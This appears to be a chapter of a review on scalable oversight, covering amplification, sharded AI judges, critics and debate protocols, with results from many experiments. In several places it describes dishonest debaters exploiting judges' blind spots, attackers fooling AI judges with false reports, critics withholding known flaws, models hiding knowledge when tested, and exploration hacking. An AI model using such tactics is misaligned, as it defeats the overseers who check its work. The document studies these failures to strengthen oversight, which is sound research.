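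This experiment, too, is mainly of historical interest, since current models can read a whole book at once, but it shows a general difficulty with splitting. A detail in chapter two may seem trivial until the last chapter explains it. If the summary of chapter two leaves it out, later summaries can miss the point of the book even if each one is faithful to its input.

### Dividing a checklist between judges

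The strongest recent evidence for dividing work comes from *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026). An AI judge often has to check a long piece of work against dozens of requirements. With sharding, several separate runs of the same judge each see all the evidence but check only some of the requirements.

The experiment compared this with one run that judged everything, and with one run that judged everything but had the combined budget of all the separate runs. This second comparison matters because sharding might otherwise win simply by using more computation. The score was Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human experts beyond what chance would produce:

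κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Task and judge | One run | One run, full budget | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research replication, 116 requirements, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 |
| Legal work, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
| Clinical trials, 22 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |

So when a judge had too many decisions to make at once, dividing the list helped, but a larger budget did little. Stronger judges gained nothing from dividing the list on the clinical trials, probably because 22 questions didn't overload them. Smaller groups weren't always better. In one comparison, judging requirements in groups of 32 gave a kappa of 0.86 and used about one twenty-third as many input tokens as judging them one at a time, which gave 0.73.

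Sharding also made the judge harder to fool. In one test, an attacker left the work unchanged but claimed in eight different reports that it met every requirement, then submitted the report the judge rated highest. On one research replication, a single run accepted 8% of the unmet requirements without this attack and 30% with it, while the sharded judge accepted 4%.

Sharding worked less well when the attacker argued persuasively for each requirement separately. On the legal tasks, such arguments raised the share of requirements wrongly accepted from 33% to 51%, and sharding only brought it down to 40%. Adding a model that argued the other side reduced it to 16%.

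In all three fields, experts had already written the list of requirements, so sharding only had to distribute them. That is much easier than deciding how to split a hard question. When Akinwande and colleagues broke single requirements into smaller checks, accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell. Their results are therefore good evidence for dividing long checklists, but not for the more ambitious assumption behind iterated amplification.

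### One chemistry question, checked both ways

One example question is about erythro-3-bromo-2-butanol, a molecule with a chain of four carbon atoms, an OH group on the second and a bromine atom on the third. A chemist starts with only one of its two mirror-image forms and adds strong hydrobromic acid, which replaces the OH with another bromine. Does the product rotate polarised light?

The correct answer is no. Suppose the policy says yes, because the new bromine attacks from behind and turns the carbon inside out, like an umbrella in the wind. The overseer splits this argument into four questions:

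| Sub-question | Answer | How a non-expert can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which group does the acid replace? | The OH group | Textbook |
| When bromide replaces a group in a single step, what happens to the carbon? | It turns inside out | Textbook |
| If this carbon turns inside out, does the product differ from its mirror image? | Yes | Molecular model kit |
| Does a pure sample of one mirror-image form rotate polarised light? | Yes | Textbook |

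All four answers are right, but the conclusion is wrong. The error is in how the question was split, which assumes that the new bromine attacks the carbon directly. But the bromine already in the molecule acts first, pushing out the OH as water and forming a temporary three-membered ring. The new bromine then opens the ring from the opposite side. The product has two halves that mirror each other, so it doesn't rotate light.

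None of the sub-questions mentions the neighbouring bromine, so a copy of the model that sees only the second sub-question has no information about it. The overseer would need to ask whether any other part of the molecule takes part in the reaction, but only someone who already knows a fair amount of chemistry would know to ask that.

A critic reads the whole solution, so it has a better chance of noticing the problem. It might write that the neighbouring bromine attacks first, so the original arrangement survives. The overseer can look up this effect and use a model kit to confirm that the resulting molecule is symmetrical, but she can't easily establish that the effect occurs in this particular reaction.

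A mistaken critic might object instead that the OH leaves first, so the new bromine can attack from either side. Textbooks also describe that mechanism, which would produce a mixture that still rotates light. The overseer now has two plausible critiques that lead to opposite answers. She could probably find the original experiment for this reaction, from 1939, but a newly written exam question may have no such source.

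### Objections and replies

**Some questions may not split into parts that are easier to check.** Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. The answer depends on economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate. Expert judgement can also rest on recognising patterns that the expert can't put into words.

Supporters of amplification can reply that the question doesn't have to be split perfectly. The person and the copies of the model only need to do somewhat better together than the model does alone, and the trained model can solve the problem in its own way. But progress stops if none of them comes up with the missing idea, as in the chemistry example. Researchers could test whether splitting helps by having non-experts split verified exam questions and checking whether the combined answers are correct more often than the model's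 direct answers.

**Small errors can add up.** If an answer depends on 64 sub-answers and each is right 99% of the time, all of them are right only 0.99⁶⁴, or 53%, of the time. Asking each sub-question three times and taking the majority would raise this to about 98% if the errors were independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Some errors don't affect the final answer, though. A person who combines the answers can notice when two of them contradict each other, but not when they are consistently wrong.

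**A critic may recognise a flaw and not report it, even with no intent to deceive.** If it is rewarded when people rate its critique highly, it may get more reward for pointing out an obvious small flaw than a serious one they can't confirm. Experimenters can plant flaws to measure how many a critic fails to report. Comparing the flaws it recognises with those it explains can suggest how many of the unreported ones it had recognised.

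Neither check is reliable against a model that deliberately hides what it knows. The model could report the planted flaws if it recognised them as a test. It could also call a flawed answer correct whenever asked, so no gap would appear. One possible remedy is to reward the critic for successfully opposing the answer, which makes the set-up similar to debate.

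## How debate is meant to work

A critic rewarded for attacking an answer needs an opponent who can defend it, or the overseer will hear only the attack. Debate trains two models to do both. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game:

1. Two models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
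3. A judge reads the debate and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

The debate is a zero-sum game, so neither model gains by covering up the other's mistakes. The judge only has to decide the point still in dispute at the end, not find the answer or check every statement. After training, developers can use a model's opening answer without running the debate.

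Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If both play well, each makes the point that matters most at that moment, so this short exchange represents all the arguments they could have made, including those about beaches or prices that they never raise.

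The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies should expect to lose to one who exposes the lie. The hope is therefore that both debaters will be honest in every Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Their judge, a small image classifier, recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. Two players controlled by a search program then revealed three pixels each, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player didn't have to name a digit in advance, so making debaters commit to an answer helps the honest one.

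### What a limited judge can decide

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program and asked which problems it could settle.

| What the judge does | Class of problems | Example |
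|---|---|---|
| Works alone | P | Is this number prime? |
| Checks a solution from one model | NP | What are the factors of this number? |
| Judges a debate with polynomially many turns | PSPACE | Who wins this turn-limited game of Go with perfect play? |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP. Debate can solve PSPACE problems because it is structured like a game. Alice is right if she can make a statement that leaves her a good answer to whatever Bob replies, and so on to the end. A beginner at Go can't say which opening move is best, but can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

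The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge doesn't have to limit what training can achieve, as long as the debaters play perfectly.

### A thousand steps and one check

Suppose Alice adds up a ledger with 1,024 entries and reports the final balance. She misread entry 700, so her total is wrong. Bob has the right total, but the judge has time to check only one entry.

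Alice first states the balance after entry 512. Since the starting balance is right and the final one is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake. Bob accepts that balance and picks entries 513 to 1,024. Alice then states the balance after entry 768, and Bob picks entries 513 to 768. Each round halves the disputed range, so after ten rounds only entry 700 is left. The debaters agree on the balance just before it, so the judge does one addition and sees that Alice is wrong.

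Alice can't avoid being caught by lying about the balance at a midpoint. If she changes the balance after entry 512 so that the second half adds up, the first half no longer does. If her ledger had been correct, every range Bob could pick would have been correct too, and he would have lost at the last entry. A ledger of a million entries would take only twenty rounds.

But Bob has to pick the faulty half every time. If he has a 95% chance of being right on each of the ten picks, he reaches the bad entry in only about 60% of debates (0.95¹⁰).

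### When neither debater can find the flaw

Bob may know that a long argument is wrong without knowing where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a huge number that is the product of two primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known fast way to find them.

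Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Both debaters can know that she is wrong, yet Bob can't say which range to examine. If he had to guess at each of ten halvings, he would reach a range that contains a factor in one of 1,024 debates on average.

The judge can't solve this by taking Bob's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any long, correct argument. In this example, an honest Bob could win by showing the judge the Miller–Rabin test, if the rules let him make his own case. On other questions, his reasons for doubting Alice may be as hard to check as her argument.

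Obfuscated arguments also came up in Barnes' experiments without anyone trying to produce them. Irving has since said that later experiments on scalable oversight were too underpowered to detect the problem, so its absence from their results is weak evidence that it has gone away. The critics tested on GPQA Diamond showed a milder form of the problem, since they often flagged a flawed solution without naming the right error.

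### Writing out the whole argument

One solution, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, is to make Alice write down every step of her argument. Bob then points to one mistake, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can read the whole argument in about the time it takes to produce, so he no longer has to guess. Alice's trick with the prime number fails because she would have to write out a check for every possible factor.

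The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For an argument with T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T × log T, which is little more than the work of solving the problem. The number of human judgments stays constant regardless of the argument's length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgments on which people disagree. Suppose Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out as badly flawed. She must estimate what share of people would agree with leaving it out, for instance three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

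This version works best if the conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on small shifts in opinion. Suppose the probability of a "yes" moves by at most one percentage point on every question put to people. The probability of a "yes" at the end must then move by less than K points, and the number of judgments needed grows with K². It is constant only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. With K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step, because the protocol checks Alice's estimate to within about 0.2 percentage points. (A version that the authors checked by computer has different constants.)

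The larger burden is the written argument. A model that submits a computer program would have to document why every piece works, in steps a person could follow. A very capable model may reach correct answers that have no such argument of manageable length.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, keeps the splitting but changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the false claim:

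1. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to examine and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for human judgment.

Alice earns reward when Bob's estimates disagree with each other or with the final human judgment, as long as she correctly said whether his estimate was too high or too low. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can call each one 90% likely and still say the whole claim is false, because he is sure that exactly one of the ten is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that subclaim the same way in the next round,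 he is off by about one point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't reliably fault, using computation comparable to hers. But the computation he needs rises exponentially with the number of subclaims, so each claim can be split into only a few at a time.

The weakness is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by doubting many of their parts a little. To rule this out, the theorem requires stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if

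probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means the conclusion survives a few mistakes. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. To overturn it, someone would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies. If they choose that quarter at random, each favourable study fails with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4.

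An argument in which every step must hold is much more fragile. In the ledger, both halves of each range have to be right, so ρ is 2 at every split. After d splits, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/2,048 for ten splits. Bob's estimates have to be precise enough that their errors don't swamp that reward. The computation he needs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so it increases by a factor of at least four million. Writing out the 1,024 entries would take far less computation. Prover-estimator debate therefore works better for conclusions supported by plenty of overlapping evidence than for long proofs.

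If the only available arguments are unstable, Alice loses even when she is right, but Bob can still beat false arguments. So the protocol gives up some usefulness for safety. Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim her argument might lead to. A July 2026 revision corrected the original theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) shows that a property closely related to stability determines exactly which problems this kind of recursive debate can solve efficiently. In its protocol, Bob only has to understand the argument well enough to pick parts that could change the outcome, and he doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are wrong. The limit on which problems debate can solve efficiently holds as long as the debaters can only ask for human judgments and can't exploit how people arrive at them.

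### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits (zeros and ones) a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. If the computation has m operations, the judge needs at most

log₂(m) + 3

bits. For 1,024 operations, this means ten bits to read which operation Bob has chosen, and three for its two inputs and the result Alice claims. The judge then makes a single check.

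For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it at around 20 for an input of a million bits, which is about the minimum for a problem whose answer depends on the whole input. By their formula, a computation with a trillion operations could need up to 43.

Unlike a person making 20 difficult decisions, the judge here applies a known rule to a few symbols and never makes a mistake. The debaters again have unlimited computing power. The result shows that reading time need not be an obstacle, but a person may still find the one remaining step hard to judge.

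### Mistakes that a debater can aim for

The last step of a debate may be short but still use concepts unfamiliar to the judge. Irving and colleagues argue that a layperson can often check whether a conclusion follows from statements both debaters accept, even without understanding every word. They admit that this argument will leave readers uneasy.

Some evidence supports that unease. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable. *AI safety via debate* also mentions belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds right. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats an earlier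 suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

A judge's random mistakes do limited damage, because a majority vote among several judges cancels out most of them. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because training rewards Alice for putting her false step where the judge will accept it. Bob can then show the judge the flaw and still lose, and judges with the same blind spot would all vote for Alice. Doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate don't fix this, because their theorems treat human judgments as the standard of truth.

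Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests juries whose members have different biases. Such a jury helps only to the extent that a lie that fools one member doesn't fool the others.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury on claims about science and technology. After reading debates, human groups were right 62.5% of the time by majority vote and 65.3% when confident votes counted for more. Individuals in the same data scored about 61%, so voting added little. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 72 groups, which would give each a margin of error of about 11 points.

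With AI judges, adding more copies of one model did not reliably help. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.9% before discussing a debate and 48.1% afterwards, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. This modestly supports diverse juries, but the mixed panels also had varied personas, and prompts had given many of the judges false initial beliefs. The debaters argued for assigned statements and were not trained to exploit the judges, so the experiment did not test the attack Voudouris and colleagues worry about.

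Designers can also change the procedure around the judge. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses choices such as when to ask a human, whether to include counterarguments and how to train judges, and presents them as a partial remedy for such errors.

### Two relatives of debate

Market making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, replaces one debater with a forecaster. The forecaster predicts what the judge will believe after hearing all the arguments, and a second model earns reward for statements that change the forecast. The forecast becomes the answer when no further statement can change it. Neither model has to defend a fixed side, so the second model can expose weaknesses in its own earlier arguments. But a falsehood still becomes the answer if it convinces the judge and no later statement can change the judge's mind.

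Prover-verifier games train the judge as well. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a small verifier to tell correct maths solutions from incorrect ones. A stronger model wrote both kinds, and in its "sneaky" role it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Zhang and colleagues note that the training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. However, the verifier learned from known answers, and debate is meant to work on questions where no answer is known.

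### What an exam leaves untested

In an exam experiment, researchers usually assign opposite answers to existing models and let them exchange a few speeches. They then use the answer key to measure how often the judge picks the correct side, but the theorems about debate depend on much more than what these experiments test.

| Theorem | Assumptions that such an experiment leaves untested |
|---|---|
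| Debate can decide any problem in PSPACE | Debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly; the judge applies a suitable rule without error |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Alice can write out the full argument in steps people can check; debaters predict human judgments accurately; small shifts in opinion don't overturn the conclusion |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice can find a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim; Bob can afford the extra computation; training reaches the equilibrium |
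| A logarithmic number of bits is enough | Debaters have unlimited computing power; the judge applies a known rule to the disputed step without error |

Even if honesty wins in equilibrium, training may never reach that equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them starts lying again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes another problem, exploration hacking, in which debaters fail to try certain strategies during training. An experiment with fixed models can't detect either problem.

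Researchers could test for obfuscation using an exam with long, flawed solutions, an answer key that gives the location of each error, and correct solutions of similar length for comparison. Before each debate, they would ask Bob whether the solution is wrong and where. If he often recognises that a solution is flawed but can't locate the error, and then loses those debates, obfuscation is a likely cause.

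## Testing debate on questions with known answers

Most tests of debate have used people or existing models as debaters, without training them on the outcomes of the debates. In some of these experiments debate helped judges a great deal, and in others it had no effect or made their judgments worse.

### Stories that the judge hasn't read

The earliest experiments used QuALITY's questions about long stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran two of these experiments in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. The judges could look at the story but had too little time to read it properly. In one experiment each side wrote a single argument, and in the other each side could also answer its opponent. Neither kind of debate made the judges more accurate, but short excerpts that people had picked from the story did.

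Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge completely and recruited better debaters, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software marked genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. The team also ran assigned consultancies, and repeated both set-ups with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, but kept human judges throughout.

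| Who argued | Judge accuracy, debate | Judge accuracy, consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 sessions) |

The ten-point advantage of human debate is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy about four months after it began collecting debates.

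GPT-4's results look different from the human results mainly because it was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges chose correctly 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for a right one. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of sessions. GPT-4 was also a poor debater, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated its earlier quotes.

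Michael and colleagues then reviewed the sessions that judges got wrong. In 46% of the failed human debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. These percentages are rough because there were only about 25 failures of each kind. More skilled experts would probably make debate work better, because honest debaters would miss less evidence, but they would probably make consultancy worse, because dishonest consultants would hide more.

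In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debates between language models raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This is still the most encouraging result for debate between prompted models.

Khan and colleagues' result may owe more to the quotations than to the debate. Kenton and colleagues point out that further rounds didn't help Khan's judges, who also seem to have done better with the verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. If so, the debaters helped mostly by finding relevant passages in a text the judge couldn't read. Parrish and colleagues' finding about excerpts is consistent with this.

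### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three had a text that only the debaters could read: a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, a version of GPQA in which the hidden text was the question writer's explanation of the right answer, and QuALITY.

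On the other six tasks, judge and debaters saw the same material. These were ordinary GPQA, MMLU, school maths, artificial logic puzzles, questions that invite common misconceptions, and university-level questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in every debate and consultancy, for three rounds of up to 150 words per turn. This is how four AI judges did with debate, compared with answering on their own:

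| Judge | Hidden text | Nothing hidden, text-only tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task, but assigned consultancy is a weak baseline. On tasks with a text normally hidden from the judge, every judge, even Gemma 7B, did best when given the text to read.

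The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro matter most for oversight. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no ability gap, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments. Debate gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro little or no benefit. GPT-3.5's gain is weak evidence by itself, because with four judges there is about a one-in-seven chance that at least one result would look this good by luck.

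One round of debate worked about as well as three, and letting the debaters choose the most persuasive of four drafts didn't help the judge. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict sometimes made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then relied on their own poor reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments.

They also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge ignored this. The other 12 were about misconceptions. In half of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater used a reading that suited its answer.

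On the logic puzzles, the honest debater often refuted the lie and still lost. So even if debaters find it harder to lie than to refute a lie, that may not help the judge.

### When the model picks its own side

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends its own answer and the other must argue against it.

In open consultancy, the judge was about equally likely to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, judges accepted slightly fewer right answers but caught many more wrong ones. Invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose the model is right 84% of the time:

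| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Open debate | 82% | 55% | 76% |

Someone who only needs an answer has no reason to run the debate. But open consultancy is useless as a training reward, because it rewards the model equally for right and wrong answers. With open debate, a right answer raises the model's chance of approval by 27 percentage points.

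On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with open debate and open consultancy, but weaker judges did worse with open debate. On the tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. Kenton and colleagues still see catching wrong answers as the more important ability for training.

### A critic that is free to agree

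Elasky and colleagues let the second model choose whether to agree with the first. One model proposes a solution, and the second, a critic, says whether it agrees and why, so neither has to defend something it considers false. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is right. They compare this with open consultancy, where only the proposer speaks.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The gains below are in points of macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The last column shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had checked the solution itself.

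| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

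With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate.

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judges in those two pairings also stopped checking solutions once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement and pick a side instead. All five critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone doesn't predict whether debate will help.

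It isn't clear which of the two conditions matters more, because in each of these five pairings either both held or both failed. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability could explain part of the result.

When debate helped, it did so mostly by getting judges to reject more wrong solutions. Their false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their false rejection rate hardly changed. This is encouraging for training, because a policy can learn to exploit false approvals.

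Rebuttals added almost nothing, since verdicts based on the opening statements alone matched those based on the full debate 94 to 99% of the time. The judges' scores also ended up within three points of the critic's own score, so using the critic's verdicts directly would have worked about as well. This suggests that the judges were mostly repeating the verdict of a better-informed model. That was reasonable here because these critics had no incentive to be anything but accurate, but a critic that had learned to win debates might be less trustworthy.

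### People as judges

Two recent studies tested people on factual claims instead of stories, and recorded what they believed beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half sceptical, judged claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o argued using reference sources, and participants could ask questions.

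Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and controlled nuclear fusion. The main debate experiment had 92 participants and the consultancy experiment had 80. Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for instance that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

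The last two columns below, derived from the published figures, show how many people went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong.

| Study and method | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2%, 70.1% | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4%, 60.0% | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3%, 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
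| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3%, 48.8% | 41% | 44% |

In both studies, people gave up far fewer right answers with debate than with consultancy, but debate corrected no more wrong ones. A consultant who argues for a falsehood can talk someone out of a correct belief, while in a debate the opponent gives that person reasons to keep it. This may be the clearest benefit of debate for human judges, though it is partly due to the baseline, since a consultant who chose its own side would argue for fewer falsehoods.

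In Carro and colleagues' study of debate, 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But final accuracy among the 92 participants was a modest 57.6%, with a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing between the two statements. The difference from consultancy's 48.8% could also be due to chance. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate.

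Rahman and colleagues have more data, with 448 sessions of each kind, but the sessions aren't fully independent because each person took part in several. Debate was most useful to people with mainstream views, who scored 71.1% after debates and 55.9% after consultancies. Sceptics scored 69.0% after debates and 64.3% after consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

Mainstream participants did badly in consultancy because they were easily talked out of correct answers. When they started with the correct answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% kept it, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics. The sceptics' views on the pandemic didn't stop them from learning from debates, which raised their accuracy by seven points, as much as everyone else's.

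### AI judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges, with mixed results:

| AI judge | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9%, 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8%, 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4%, 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3%, 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8%, 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3%, 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the drop for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these judges could already tell the true statement from the false one without the debate, so it could help them only a little, and every argument for the false statement could mislead them.

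The table also shows that participants would have been right about 93% of the time if they had skipped the debate and asked Gemini 3 Flash, compared with the 57.6% they reached. Asking the model isn't a fair substitute for oversight, because it assumes that the model is honest. But the gap shows that these debates conveyed only a small part of the information the debaters probably had.

In another version, AI judges received prompts assigning them either true or false beliefs about a topic. Their average accuracy before the debate was about 50%, and debate helped some of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. When the assigned beliefs were false, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret, because a model playing a sceptic may simply be following its instructions when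 it refuses to change its mind. When Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges human-like personas, the judges' accuracy after debate was 78.5%, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas and 70.1% for people.

### Asking the models to settle it themselves

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced competitive debate with cooperation. They used multiple-choice questions from GPQA, HLE and SuperGPQA, a larger exam that covers 285 graduate-level subjects. Two strong models answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only the 620 cases in which exactly one answer matched the answer key.

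In debate, each model had to defend its own answer for five rounds. In the cooperative version, each looked for the point that caused their disagreement and could switch to the other's answer. A much weaker model, the judge, then gave the final answer. In another baseline, the judge read arguments from two models that hadn't seen each other's work.

The study gives exact figures for debate on GPQA, which Kenton and colleagues published only as a chart:

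| Arguing models | Judge | Judge alone | Separate arguments | Debate | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o mini | 24.6% | 60.9% | 63.9% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma 3 4B | 26.2% | 52.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-4o mini | 22.8% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemma 3 4B | 22.8% | 45.2% | 46.8% | 74.3% |

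GPT-4o mini scored 24.6% as a judge alone and 63.9% with debate, but the second task was easier. The judge alone had to choose among all the options, while the debate narrowed the choice to two answers, one of which was always right, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Compared with that baseline, the debates helped GPT-4o mini but not Gemma 3 4B.

Averaged over all three exams, debate scored 49.2%, cooperation 62.1% and separate arguments 57.0%. Always accepting the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, more than any of the three methods. Debate did worst on HLE, where scores ranged from 33% to 44%, below the 50% that judges would be expected to get by guessing. Errors in HLE's answer key may have contributed to the low scores.

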